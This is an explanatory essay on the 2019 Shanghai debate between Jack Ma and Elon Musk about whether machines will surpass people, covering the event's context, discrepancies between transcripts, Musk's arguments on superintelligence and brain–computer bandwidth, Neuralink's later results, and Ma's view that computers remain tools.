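# The 2019 debate between Jack Ma and Elon Musk on artificial intelligence

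## What happened in Shanghai on 29 August 2019

On Thursday 29 August 2019, Jack Ma, chairman of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, and Elon Musk, chief executive of the American carmaker Tesla, discussed artificial intelligence on stage in Shanghai for about 45 minutes. Musk said machines would soon surpass people in every way. Ma said this was impossible because people make the machines, and that AI was no threat. It was their first joint appearance, according to Reuters' *Tesla's Musk and Alibaba's Ma meet for the first time in Shanghai* (2019). The discussion was part of the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a government-backed event that Shanghai has held every year since 2018.

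Musk talked about superintelligence from his first minute on stage. Superintelligence means a machine far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Musk had long warned of what TechNode (2019) called an "intelligence explosion", in which computers pass quickly from modest ability to far beyond the human level.

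No machine in 2019 came near AGI, let alone superintelligence. Programs could beat any human at chess or Go, and could recognise faces and transcribe speech well enough for companies to sell these services. Bloomberg's preview of the conference, *Musk to join China AI summit despite Trump ordering firms 'out'* (2019), counted anything from autonomous driving to robot waiters as AI. OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 language model, could continue a paragraph plausibly but soon became incoherent. GeekWire reported that AI researchers were saying machines would not match people in general intelligence any time soon, so Musk was disagreeing with much expert opinion as well as with Ma.

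### The two men and the conference

Ma, the co-founder of Alibaba and China's richest man, was about two weeks from retirement. Horwitz (2019), in *Tesla's Musk, Alibaba's Ma to talk at Shanghai tech event this week*, reported that he would step down as chairman in September. In his first remarks to Musk, Ma called himself "not a tech guy". That may have been a fair description of him, but it was misleading about Alibaba, which had AI laboratories in several parts of the world, including Seattle, and had invested in SenseTime and Megvii, two of the best-known Chinese AI companies.

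Musk ran Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He had co-founded OpenAI, then known mainly as a non-profit research laboratory, and Neuralink, which makes a brain–computer interface, a device that passes signals between the two. *Battle of the Billionaires* (Cook, 2019) noted that he had also invested in DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. The South China Morning Post's *AI face-off* reported that he had publicly called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and that in 2017 he and about 100 leaders in robotics and AI had urged the United Nations to act against autonomous weapons.

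WAIC is as much a state occasion as a trade fair. The Pudong government's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference to open in Shanghai* (2019) lists seven joint hosts for 2019: the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency), the ministries for science and for industry, the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the two national academies of science and engineering, and the city of Shanghai. Xinhua's *Shanghai hosts 2019 World Artificial Intelligence Conference to boost innovation* (2019) reports that more than 300 companies took part, 50% more than in 2018. Foreign firms were welcome, and IBM and China's Huawei were among the companies with projects to sign there.

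The State Council, China's cabinet, had already set out the ambition behind the event in a national AI plan issued in July 2017, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan called for China to draw level with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. It also listed original theory, core algorithms and high-end chips among the things China lacked. Having a famous American founder on stage on the opening day made the 2030 goal look more credible, and Bloomberg's reporters wondered why Musk would risk annoying his own government by attending.

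### The trade war and the Tesla factory

The trade dispute between the United States and China had given Musk a reason to stay away. On Friday 23 August, six days before the talk, China announced extra tariffs on $75 billion of American goods. President Donald Trump responded on Twitter that American companies were "hereby ordered" to start looking for an alternative to China, and the same day he announced additional duties on some $550 billion of Chinese goods. Gallu (2019) reported that afternoon, in *Trump Poised to Escalate China Trade War Even Further Within Hours*, that it was unclear what law allowed the order. Trump later cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with a foreign country after declaring a national emergency (Debevoise, 2019).

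The tariffs mattered more to Musk than to most American executives. China's new measures brought back a suspended 25% duty on American cars from December, and by Gallu's figures the total tariff on some of them would reach 50%. Cars built in China would avoid the tariff, and Tesla was finishing a $5 billion factory at Lingang, in Shanghai's free-trade zone. It was Tesla's first plant abroad, and the South China Morning Post expected production to start by the end of the year at an initial 250,000 vehicles annually. Tesla's sales in China had risen by more than 40% in the first half of 2019, to nearly $1.5 billion. After years of negotiation, Tesla had also become the first foreign carmaker to own its Chinese plant outright, a valuable concession from the government that was now hosting Musk.

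On stage in Shanghai, neither man mentioned the trade war, Trump's order or Ma's retirement, though both had spoken freely about trade before. Early in 2018 Musk complained to Trump on Twitter about China's 25% tariff on imported cars, and late that year Ma called the trade war "the most stupid thing in this world". On the Monday of the conference week, Ma told an audience in Chongqing that China and the United States could enter the digital era only by working together on technology.

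Musk and Ma did discuss the Tesla factory, although BusinessLIVE's *Elon Musk and Jack Ma offer the same old, same old*, a Reuters story, wrongly lists it among the subjects they avoided. In the full text of the conversation, which Boreham and Ding published in *Musk, Ma differ on status of computers vs humans* on the Shanghai news site SHINE, Musk praises the factory and the speed of the Tesla China team at some length, calling it a good story for the world to see. Near the end, Ma says he is happy to have the factory in China.

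### How the conversation ran

The organisers provided no moderator. Both men spoke in English to a largely Chinese audience in the hall and to livestream viewers. The state broadcaster CGTN (2019) explained that the Chinese press billed the event as a clash between "the two Mas" because Musk's name in Chinese is Masike.

ITPro's *Ma and Musk trade clashing view in AI threat* reports that the two men took no questions from a host or the audience. The South China Morning Post, however, mentions a series of questions prepared beforehand from Chinese internet users, and the transcript supports this. Ma's loose, conversational English sometimes turns formal, as when he asks whether Musk has advice for young professionals who want a career in AI, or whether AI can help with environmental sustainability. He was probably reading from a list. In practice he was both debater and chairman, and he changed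 the subject several times just after Musk had made a point that needed an answer.

They began with AI. Musk said he had heard that "AI" sounds like the Chinese word for love, and Ma said he preferred to read the letters as "Alibaba Intelligence". Musk then argued that people badly underestimate what is coming. Ma answered that the people who worry have "college smartness", while street-smart people are never scared. Musk said that this sounded like famous last words. Ma changed the subject to Mars and then to jobs, and said he looked forward to a 12-hour working week. A few months earlier, he had praised the 72-hour week that Chinese technology workers call 996. Ma then turned to education.

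More than halfway through, they finally argued directly about whether people can make something smarter than themselves. Ma said it was impossible. Musk said he very much disagreed, and each man challenged the other to give an example. This exchange was the closest the event came to a conventional debate.

Musk then turned to falling birth rates, and Ma agreed completely. Ma went on to talk about love, which he said people do better than machines because it follows no logic. An announcer interrupted to say five minutes remained and to ask for a last question. Ma let Musk pick, suggesting cars or autonomy, and Musk said, "I choose life." They finished by discussing ageing, the environment and how long people might live. Musk thought it was probably good that people eventually die. Ma said in his closing words that it was great to die, and Musk spoke last, saying, "Fight for the light of consciousness."

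### The exchange about Mars

Ma introduced Mars as "something fun" and said at once that he had no interest in going. Musk answered seriously, starting from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have seen no other civilisation in such an old and large universe. He reasoned that because nobody has met any aliens, people should not take it for granted that consciousness will continue. However careful people are, he argued, there is some chance that an outside force or an "unforced error" will destroy civilisation or leave it too damaged to reach another planet. A settlement on Mars would keep consciousness going if that happened. Life has only now become able to leave Earth, after four and a half billion years, and Musk thought it wise to assume that the opportunity would be short, since nobody knows how long it will last.

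Ma replied that somebody has to care for the 7.4 billion people on Earth. He said that people live for 100 years and cannot solve every problem of the far future. He allowed that the world needs a hero like Musk, but said that it needs more heroes who improve things at home every day. He also joked that you can easily get to Mars by stepping off a tall building, since you never come back from either. Musk told him that was not how it worked.

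Musk then asked for less than 1% of the Earth's resources, an amount somewhere between what people spend on lipstick and what they spend on health care. He went on to suggest half a percent of world output, perhaps 1%. Half a percent of world output in 2019 was more than $400 billion, around twenty times NASA's budget. Ma objected to where talented people put their attention, but he did not press Musk on the amount or dispute the chance of a catastrophe. He returned to his objection in the last minutes, when he said that clearing rubbish out of the oceans was harder than going to Mars.

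For much of the rest of the conversation, too, Musk was thinking about the survival of civilisation over very long periods and Ma about the next hundred years. When Musk later said that people did not have much time, Ma had to ask what for. Musk meant brain–computer interfaces, which he thought people would need to keep up with AI. Ma said he never worried about things he could not solve, and suggested they talk about education.

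### The state of the record

The published versions of the conversation differ, sometimes enough to change the meaning. Boreham and Ding's text is the fullest and the best guide to the order of events. Bloomberg's *When Elon Met Jack* (2019) groups edited excerpts by theme and changes the order of some lines. It puts Ma's statement that machines will never control people near the top, where it seems to answer Musk's opening. On stage, Ma said this only after they had discussed Mars, jobs and education.

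The SHINE text also has obvious slips. It has Ma putting the number of babies born in China each year at 1,800 and, a little later, at 80 million, but he very likely said 18 million both times. Another slip affects Musk's argument. SHINE has him describing humanity as a biological bootloader for "biological super-intelligence". A bootloader is the small piece of code a computer needs to start. ITPro has "digital super-intelligence", which must be right, because the comparison only works if biology gives rise to something that is not biological. Musk had also used "digital superintelligence" in a tweet of August 2014, which Arena's *The Silicon Man* reproduces.

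Further on, SHINE has Musk saying that the first thing to assume is "that we are bred out", which makes no sense. An edited transcript in Wired magazine has "very dumb" instead, which fits his next words, about people making things smarter than themselves. It also fits Bloomberg's *The Time a Jet-Lagged Musk Made Alibaba’s Jack Ma Sound Grounded*, which summarizes him as arguing that people are "essentially dumb creatures". *Jack Ma and Elon Musk talk AI in Shanghai* (He and He, 2019) quotes Musk as saying he is not a naturally optimistic person. SHINE has him saying that he is, which is more likely because he immediately goes on to deny that he is preaching doom and gloom.

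Reuters transcribed two short clips from its own footage, one of Ma talking about the street smart and one of Musk talking about smart people who overrate themselves. Both transcripts match SHINE's text almost word for word, so that text is reliable for what the men argued but less reliable for any single odd word. The original recording is on YouTube, though doctored copies exist. O'Rourke (2023), in *Facebook post repackages old video to hawk cryptocurrency promise*, examined a copy with added graphics that made the two men appear to be launching a trading program.

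Reports differ on how long the debate lasted. The South China Morning Post, ITPro and He and He give 45 minutes, while Reuters gives "over half an hour" and AFP (2019) describes an "hour-long talk". Wired dates the event to Wednesday, a day early.

SHINE and Bloomberg differ on a word that matters to the central dispute. In SHINE's text, Ma says that humans can never create another "animal" smarter than themselves, while Bloomberg's excerpts have "thing". Ma plainly meant to include machines, since he was talking about them in the sentences just before, although the word "animal" would exclude them.

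## Musk's case that machines will far surpass people

Musk made his case in pieces, between jokes and Ma's changes of subject. Put in order, his argument was roughly that computers improve very fast and have already passed people at one skill after another. He said that only the end of civilisation would stop them at the human level. In his view, most people, including AI researchers, miss this because they assume human intelligence is the top of the scale. Once machines are far above that level, he argued, people will be too slow even to talk to them unless they connect their brains to computers. Every step is in Boreham and Ding's transcript, although Musk had already reached the last one by the end of his first speech.

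### The chimpanzee and the boot loader

Musk first complained that people picture AI as "a smart human". He asked whether a chimpanzee can understand humans, and said that people must seem like strange aliens to chimpanzees. He expected the gap between AI and people to be much greater than the gap between people and chimpanzees, and said it would be amazing if it were that small.

Musk's comparison with chimpanzees explains what he means by superintelligence better than a definition would. A chimpanzee that watches people build a power station does not know what electricity is, or why anyone would want it. Musk thinks people may one day be just as lost when they watch what machines are doing. But the comparison gives no reason to expect that AI will ever pass the human level. Musk could have made a stronger argument by adding that a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's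 and has much the same parts, which suggests that a fairly modest change can make a very large difference to what a mind can do.

Musk then said that the biggest mistake AI researchers make is to assume that they are intelligent. Compared with AI, he said, they are not, and many of them therefore cannot imagine anything smarter than themselves. That may be true of some researchers, but the argument is circular, because they seem unintelligent only in comparison with a machine that nobody has built yet. If people cannot imagine a mind far above their own, neither can Musk, and he had no basis for his prediction, a minute later, that AI would grow impatient with human speech.

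Musk later offered another explanation. He compared awareness of technology to a mostly flat landscape with a few very tall spires, and said that only someone on a spire can see its shape. This fits badly with his first explanation, because the people most likely to be on the spire for AI in 2019 were the researchers he had accused of making the biggest mistake.

Musk was already comparing humanity to a boot loader before the debate. In the August 2014 tweet that Arena reproduces, he hoped that people were not just the boot loader for digital superintelligence, but added that it was "increasingly probable" that they were. In Shanghai he left out the hope and argued that biology had to come first because silicon circuits could not have evolved on their own. He repeated the idea in April 2025. A boot loader has nothing left to do once the computer has started. Musk gave no reason for thinking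 the same will be true of people, only for why biology had to come first.

### From Pong to the end of civilisation

Musk's first evidence that machines will far surpass people was the progress of video games. *Pong*, released in 1972, consisted of two rectangles and a square, but by 2019 millions of people were playing together in photorealistic worlds. He said that if one assumes "any rate of improvement at all", games will become indistinguishable from reality unless civilisation ends first.

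Improvement at just any rate does not guarantee that machines will far surpass people, because the gains can keep shrinking. A technology that gains ten points in one decade, five in the next, two and a half in the one after, and so on will improve forever but never gain more than twenty points in total, so it will never reach a goal thirty points away. Musk tried to allow for a slowdown by supposing that the pace fell by a factor of a thousand and progress continued for 1,000 or 10,000 years, still a tiny stretch of time in a universe 13.8 billion years old. His numbers are too small, since 10,000 years at a thousandth of the pace would bring only ten years' worth of progress. Repeating the advance from *Pong* to 2019 would take 47,000 years. That is still tiny on a cosmic scale, so he is right that a slower but steady pace only delays the result. But an argument that treats 47,000 years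 as negligible supports only the claim that machines will surpass people eventually, and does not support Musk's claim on stage that it would happen "soon".

Graphics are also an odd measure of intelligence, because they reflect a console's computing power and the amount of work artists have put in. A game in 2019 could show a convincing street, but the characters walking down it could not hold a conversation.

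After his examples from chess and Go, Musk said people would soon be "far, far surpassed in every single way". He called this guaranteed unless civilisation ended, the second time he had made that exception. But AI could also stall for lack of money, chips or ideas, or because governments forbid it. Airliners, for example, fly no faster today than they did in the 1960s, and Concorde, the one successful supersonic airliner, stopped flying in 2003. Faster travel was physically possible, but it cost too much and made too much noise.

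### Chess, Go and degrees of freedom

Musk's best evidence came from board games, which he brought up when Ma asked for an example of something people had made that was smarter than people. He said people keep changing what counts as intelligence. Skill at chess counted until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. People thought Go was safe from computers until AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Musk said playing Go against a computer was now "like trying to fight Zeus".

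Musk got some details wrong. He said that Deep Blue crushed Kasparov, but it won two games, lost one and drew three. He was right that by 2019 a phone could have crushed the world champion. He also said that AlphaZero beat AlphaGo by 100 games to nil. In fact AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go purely by playing against itself, did so in 2017, against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. AlphaZero came about two months later, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by the same method, and beat AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. The mistake doesn't weaken Musk's argument, because a single program that masters three games supports it better than one that masters only Go.

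Go programs that outplay the best humans turned out to have a weakness. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the best Go programs. Pelrine had no computer help during play but used a tactic that another program had found by searching for KataGo's weaknesses. A machine can play far above the human level on average and still lose to a tactic that a good club player would notice.

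Musk then tried to explain what the victories had in common, saying that AI solves problems with more and more "degrees of freedom". Engineers use the phrase for the independent ways in which a mechanism can move, but Musk used it more loosely, for the number of situations that can arise. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, chess somewhere near 5 × 10⁴⁴, and Go about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰. "The thing with the most degrees of freedom is reality", he said, and he expected AI to reach that point by the same steps.

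Musk uses "solve" in more than one sense. In mathematics, a game is solved when someone has proved what happens if both sides play perfectly and has a strategy that secures that result. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta solved checkers in this sense in 2007, and the result is a draw. Musk said that "literally every version of checkers is known" and that it was not very hard. But the proof took 18 years and relied on showing that the team could ignore nearly all of the positions. Chess and full-sized Go are far too large for such a proof. AlphaZero beats people at both games, which is a much weaker achievement than solving them but probably the one that matters for Musk's argument.

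Musk reasons by analogy from games to reality. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself because the rules of Go are short and exact and every game ends with a clear winner. Nobody has a complete set of rules for reality that a computer can simulate at high speed, and people disagree about what counts as success. A robot surgeon also cannot learn by trial and error on real patients, because its mistakes could kill them.

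The number of possible situations is also a poor measure of a task's difficulty. There are about 10²⁰⁰ ways to pick two 100-digit numbers, far more than there are positions in Go, yet a cheap computer can multiply them instantly. Most robots in 2019 still couldn't fold a basket of laundry, which a child can do. Machines did surpass people at checkers, chess and Go in order of the number of possible positions, but those are only three examples of one kind of problem.

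Musk partly noticed that AI methods were becoming more general as well as stronger, which was better evidence for his case than the counts. Deep Blue depended on chess knowledge that experts had put in by hand, whereas AlphaZero needed only the rules. The trend continued after 2019 with large language models, which handle questions on almost any subject in ordinary words. Musk was right about the direction of progress but mostly wrong about how it would happen, because these models learned mainly from human writing and not by moving on to ever larger games.

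### The bandwidth argument

Musk thought that even if AI turned out to be friendly, people would still fall behind because they communicate too slowly. He said that anyone with a phone is already a cyborg, and that forgetting the phone feels like missing a limb. Video and pictures carry information into the brain quickly, but people send it out slowly by typing, and on phones they use two thumbs instead of ten fingers. He put human output at a few hundred bits per second, or a few kilobits "if you're going to be generous", and a computer's at a terabit (a trillion bits) per second. He said human speech would sound like whale song to a computer, and that talking to a person would be like talking to a tree.

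At 300 bits per second, a person would need about 106 years, without sleeping, to say what a terabit link carries in one second. Musk's figure for people is well above measured rates. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) collects measurements showing that speech carries about 39 bits per second in each of 17 languages. The rate is similar across languages because speakers of faster ones pack less information into each syllable. People read at 28 to 45 bits per second and understand less if they go faster. Musk himself had used a lower figure in 2017, when he told a conference in Dubai that people process 10 bits per second and computers a trillion, according to ITPro's *Elon Musk*.

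Two Caltech neuroscientists, Zheng and Meister (2024), also estimate human output at 10 bits per second in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. Their simplest example is a fast typist, who types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. Each character carries only about one bit because a reader of English could usually guess it from what came before, so the typist produces 10 bits per second. A narrator speaking at a comfortable 160 words a minute produces 13.

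Slow fingers and tongues might explain those numbers, so Zheng and Meister also looked at how fast people take in information. In blindfold Rubik's cube contests, the player studies the cube first and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, or roughly 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards managed about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised strings of binary digits managed about 5. The light-sensitive cone cells in a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

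If this is right, the bottleneck is in the brain, and an implant that bypasses the fingers will not remove it. Zheng and Meister call the belief that the bottleneck lies outside the brain "the Musk illusion". A person could think any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so it feels as though they were all going on at once, but in practice they come one at a time. They predict that Musk "could just use a telephone", because his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second however many electrodes were used.

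Other researchers dispute the exact figure. Estimates for speech range from 13 to about 40 bits per second, probably because they differ in how much they allow for a listener guessing from context, but none comes near a kilobit per second. A more serious doubt is that all the measurements come from people with ordinary bodies doing ordinary tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, grants that the brain might contain a faster stream of plans or meanings that never gets out, and that only experiments can settle how large it is. Musk's case depends on that stream existing, but Jiang doubts that reading it would help very much. At any moment a brain holds half-formed words, actions it is about to cancel and feelings the person would rather not mention, and the person would still have to decide, slowly, which of these to say.

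Matt Angle runs Paradromics, a rival of Neuralink, and so has an interest in high-capacity implants. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle defends them while accepting that people act on less than about 50 bits per second. An implant must record a great deal of brain activity to find the little that matters, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. Angle adds that blind people want to see their children's faces rather than hear them described. These are good reasons to build better implants for patients, but they don't give us reason to expect an implant to make a healthy person think fast enough to keep up with a computer.

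Musk's comparison of people to chimpanzees raises a further problem. A fast cable between a chimpanzee and a physicist would not teach the chimpanzee any physics. If AI will be as far above people as he says, the slow connection between them matters less than the difference in intelligence.

### Neuralink as the remedy

In Shanghai, Musk described the idea behind Neuralink as "If you can't beat 'em, join 'em," and said he wanted other companies to do the same. He had already argued in 2018 that people must merge with machines to meet the "existential threat" of AI, according to Axios' *Elon Musk*. On stage, however, he tied the bandwidth problem to the "benign scenario", in which AI is not hostile to people. An implant might keep people involved in what a friendly AI does, but he did not explain how it would protect them from a hostile one.

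Musk also promised that Neuralink would let people upload any subject instantly, as in the film *The Matrix*, where a character learns to fly a helicopter in seconds. People would also save and restore their minds like a video game, so that age would hardly matter. Jiang explains that skills are hard to upload because one pianist's brain activity, for example, fits that pianist's hands, muscles, hearing and years of corrected mistakes, and would not fit anyone else's. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could one day write plain facts into a brain.

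Musk founded Neuralink in 2016, and its first patient was Noland Arbaugh, the subject of Vance's *The Merge*. A surgical robot threads flexible electrodes into the brain and connects them to an implant in the skull. Software then works out which movement the patient is trying to make and turns it into a command, such as moving a cursor. Popular Science reported in *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* that only 10 to 15% of Arbaugh's electrodes and 39% of the second patient's were working. Musk nevertheless predicted that Neuralink would beat the world record for speed by orders of magnitude in the coming years.

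Neuralink measures speed with Webgrid, a game in which the player clicks on target squares in a grid. The public version has 900 squares, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, so each correct click is worth just under ten bits. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that Neuralink had 21 participants by January 2026, and that several had passed the 8 to 10 bits per second that an able-bodied person reaches with a mouse. In October the company announced a new record of 11.32 bits per second (Antipov, 2026, *Рекорд мозга*), which would be a little more than one correct click a second on the public grid. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026) adds that Neuralink had trained its decoding software on 50,000 hours of brain signals, which also made it much quicker to set up for each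 user.

The record is about three times the 3.7 bits per second that a volunteer with a wired implant reached in a 2017 Stanford study. That is real progress in nine years, but well short of even a tenfold increase.

Neuralink has also begun to decode speech. One participant with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with about one word in 17 wrong, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026), a Chinese news report. By Zheng and Meister's method, that is about 6 bits per second, or half the speed of a narrator. In comparable university work, a man with ALS used an implant from the University of California, Davis, at home for two years with 99% accuracy, according to Constantin's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026). Paradromics' *Think Fast* advertises more than 200 bits per second for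 the company's implant, but this benchmark measures how much the device can carry. Angle estimates that a speaker has to send about 40 bits per second.

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to start its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study that a company uses to support a request to sell a device. Dent (2026) reported in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* that people with ALS may be eligible. More than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's work by then, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, and the implant was still experimental. In its active trials, Neuralink reads signals from the brain. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* also lists an upcoming trial that would send signals into the brain to give blind people some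 vision. The company has so far tried that implant in a blind cat.

The hardware is also a long way from a terabit per second. According to *Bidirectional Wireless Communication for Weakly Coupled Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), the radio link in Neuralink's implant carries only about a million bits per second because an implant can use only about 0.01 watts for communication and each bit takes about 10 billionths of a joule. At that energy per bit, a terabit link would need 10,000 watts inside the skull, as much as several electric kettles.

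| Channel | Bits per second | Time to send one trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Computer link, Musk's figure | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1 second |
| Radio link of Neuralink's implant | about 1,000,000 | 12 days |
| Human speech, Musk's 2019 figure | 300 | 106 years |
| Human speech, measured in 17 languages | 39 | 810 years |
| Neuralink cursor record, October 2026 | 11.32 | 2,800 years |
| Fast typist | 10 | 3,200 years |

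Neuralink's published results show a very large gain for people who cannot move or speak. But none shows communication faster than a healthy person talking, and Musk said in 2019 that people did not have much time.

### Musk on AI before and after 2019

Musk's tone in Shanghai in 2019 was mild by his standards. He said on stage that he did not know whether the speed of technology was good or bad. In 2014 he had told students at MIT that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and had suggested that attempts to control it would be futile. He co-founded OpenAI the next year and left it in 2018. Also in 2018, he compared people to "children in a playground" who were not paying attention.

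In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause in the development of advanced AI. In Shanghai he had said that either machines would surpass people or civilisation would end, which left out the possibility of a pause. About two weeks before the letter appeared, he had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada, which he announced that July. Fortune (2023) contrasted the launch with his earlier warnings and quoted him calling himself "a huge idiot" for having left OpenAI before it became successful.

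He went to China between the letter and the launch. In June 2023 he said he had talked with senior leaders there about the risks of AI and the need for oversight, and that he expected China to regulate it. In July he added that he had warned them a superintelligence could end up running China instead of the Communist Party. This argument was shrewder than any he tried on Ma, because it gave his listeners their own reason to worry.

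Musk's forecasts have become more definite. For years he expected full AGI by 2029. In April 2024 he said that AI would be smarter than any human by the following year. Fortune (2024) compared this forecast with his missed dates for self-driving cars, Mars flights and Tesla's Cybertruck. By the end of 2025, no machine could beat the best people at everything. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he moved the date to the end of 2026 or 2027, and said that AI would be smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. He has usually put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20%, including in 2024 and early 2025.

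Musk needs to explain why he is building AI if he believes those odds, as critics have said since xAI began. He answers that AI is coming whether or not he takes part, and that he would rather take part than watch. He also says that xAI will be safer than its rivals because it aims for an AI that seeks the truth and wants to understand the universe, and such an AI would find people too interesting to destroy. AI companies commonly make the first argument, and each company that acts on it makes it truer for the others. The second is a guess about how a mind far above the human level would think, though Musk told the researchers in Shanghai that they could not imagine how such a mind would think.

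In July 2025 Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it was not (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). In early 2026 he said that he did not expect people to stay in control of machines much more intelligent than they are, and that the best they could do was to give those machines good values. By then he had combined xAI with SpaceX and was planning to put data centres in orbit.

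## Ma's case that machines will remain tools

Ma shared some of Musk's expectations about machines. "I'm sure the machine will be much more clever than human beings", he said when they reached education, and he took it for granted that computers remember and calculate better than people do. But he didn't think this mattered very much. People build the machines and decide what to use them for, so in his view a computer remains their tool however capable it becomes.

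Ma argued in short bursts of uneven English, and his case is stronger than it sounded. A fuller version, drawing partly on his earlier speeches, might run as follows. Knowledge and fast calculation are useful only to someone who wants something. People want things because they have bodies, families and a limited time to live, and living teaches them which of those things are worth having. A computer has no such life and therefore no purposes of its own. Engineers can make it far better at reaching a goal, but somebody has to give it the goal. A more capable computer is therefore a more capable tool, and it makes no sense to say that people compete with it or lose to it. Ma also said that people can never create anything smarter than themselves, but this version does not need that claim.

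Ma's argument also depends on a claim he never defended, that whoever sets a goal stays in control of the machine pursuing it. A fire that a farmer sets to clear a field can spread to a village even though the fire has no purpose of its own.

### Clever and smart

Ma said that computers may be clever but people are much smarter. Musk replied "definitely not", and Ma explained that being clever is academic and comes from knowledge, while being smart comes from experience. A medical student who has memorised the textbook is clever in this sense, while a nurse who can tell from the doorway that a patient is getting worse is smart. Near the end, Ma added that smart people know what they want and how to get it, while wise people know what they do not want.

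Ma's vocabulary changed from speech to speech, but the distinction stayed the same. *Jack Ma* (Fishwick, 2017) reports that he told a conference in Wuxi that humans have wisdom and machines have intelligence. In Davos a few months later, he said that the computer would always be "smarter than you are" but never as wise, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jack Ma on the IQ of love* (2018). In Shanghai, by contrast, he reserved "smarter" for people. Alizila, Alibaba's own news site, reports in *Jack Ma* that he told students in Seoul that anyone who competes with a computer on knowledge will lose, but that on wisdom the computer "has no chance". The distinction is probably easier to follow in Chinese, where the usual words for wisdom and intelligence, *zhihui* and *zhineng*, start with the same character and make a natural pair.

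Experience was a bad choice for a quality that machines cannot have. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself, so by Ma's definitions it was smart, because it had vast experience, but not clever, because it had no academic knowledge. Large language models learned first from human writing and look more like his clever student, but developers now also train them by having them attempt tasks repeatedly and rewarding what works.

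Ma could answer that playing a million games of Go is not the same as living. In Shanghai he said that computers have chips and people have hearts, and that wisdom comes from the heart. Two years earlier he had said that a machine has no heart, soul or belief, and that people "can control the machines", according to Quartz's *Alibaba's Jack Ma says successful leaders need EQ, IQ, and LQ*. If experience means having been hungry, ashamed or responsible for a child, AlphaGo Zero had none. But that standard keeps a machine from counting as smart simply because it is not alive, and Musk's prediction was about what machines would be able to do.

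### Racing a car

When Musk cited chess and Go, Ma replied that it is pointless for people to compete against computers. He said that only someone stupid would have tried to outrun a car. He argued that people designed Go to play against each other. He had never played it against a computer, he said, but would be happy to watch two computers fight each other.

Ma had given this answer before. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, who said the program had become "like a god of Go", according to EyeShenzhen (2017). Ma responded that the charm of the game lies in its unpredictable outcome and in the mistakes people make. In a speech that autumn he said, "AlphaGo? So what?" He said it should play AlphaGo 2.0 and that people had no need to be upset about losing, because they had created the winner, according to *The simple reason technology will never replace humans,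 according to Jack Ma* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. DeepMind held roughly that match the same year, and it produced the 100–0 score that Musk recalled imperfectly in Shanghai.

Ma has turned out to be right about games. Chess.com, the largest chess site, passed 100 million members in 2022, long after computers had overtaken the best players. Most of them want to play each other, and they use the unbeatable programs to study.

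The comparison with cars doesn't address Musk's concern, which was not about hurt pride. People don't mind that a car is faster than its driver, because the driver still decides where to go. Musk was describing machines that would also be better than people at choosing the destination.

Ma also had no quick answer when Musk asked him to name something that people do better than computers. He said people would create more tools, some much cleverer than computers, which if anything supports Musk's position. He gave his real answer a few minutes later, after they had discussed birth rates and Musk had stopped asking.

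### Love, fraud and the LQ

Ma answered that machines are better than people at things with order and logic, while people are better at things without them. He said people need no reason to love someone ("I just love him, I just love her"), but hating someone or planning to harm them has a logic to it. His example was Ant Financial, the Alibaba affiliate that runs the payment app Alipay. He said Ant teaches its machines all the bad things that bad people want to do, and the machines learn quickly and catch them. He said this was "not necessary" for good deeds, apparently meaning that they follow no pattern a machine could learn.

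This argument has some merit. Thieves with a stolen phone want to move the money before the owner notices, so they tend to make large, quick transfers to accounts the owner has never paid. A program can learn this pattern from past thefts, whereas people may send money to friends for any reason or none.

Romantic attraction is also hard to predict. In 2017 the psychologists Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel gave a machine-learning program more than 100 traits and preferences of people who went on speed dates. The program could partly predict who would be popular and who would be easy to please, but not which two people would like each other. The result may fit Ma's argument, but it does not show that a human matchmaker would have done better.

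But AI has advanced most in the area Ma reserved for people. Machine learning succeeded because it works where nobody can state the rules. Nobody can write down how to recognise an aunt's face or follow a mumbled sentence, yet computers had learned to do both by 2019. Even the machines in Ma's fraud example had to learn from cases, presumably because thieves change their methods faster than anyone can write rules against them.

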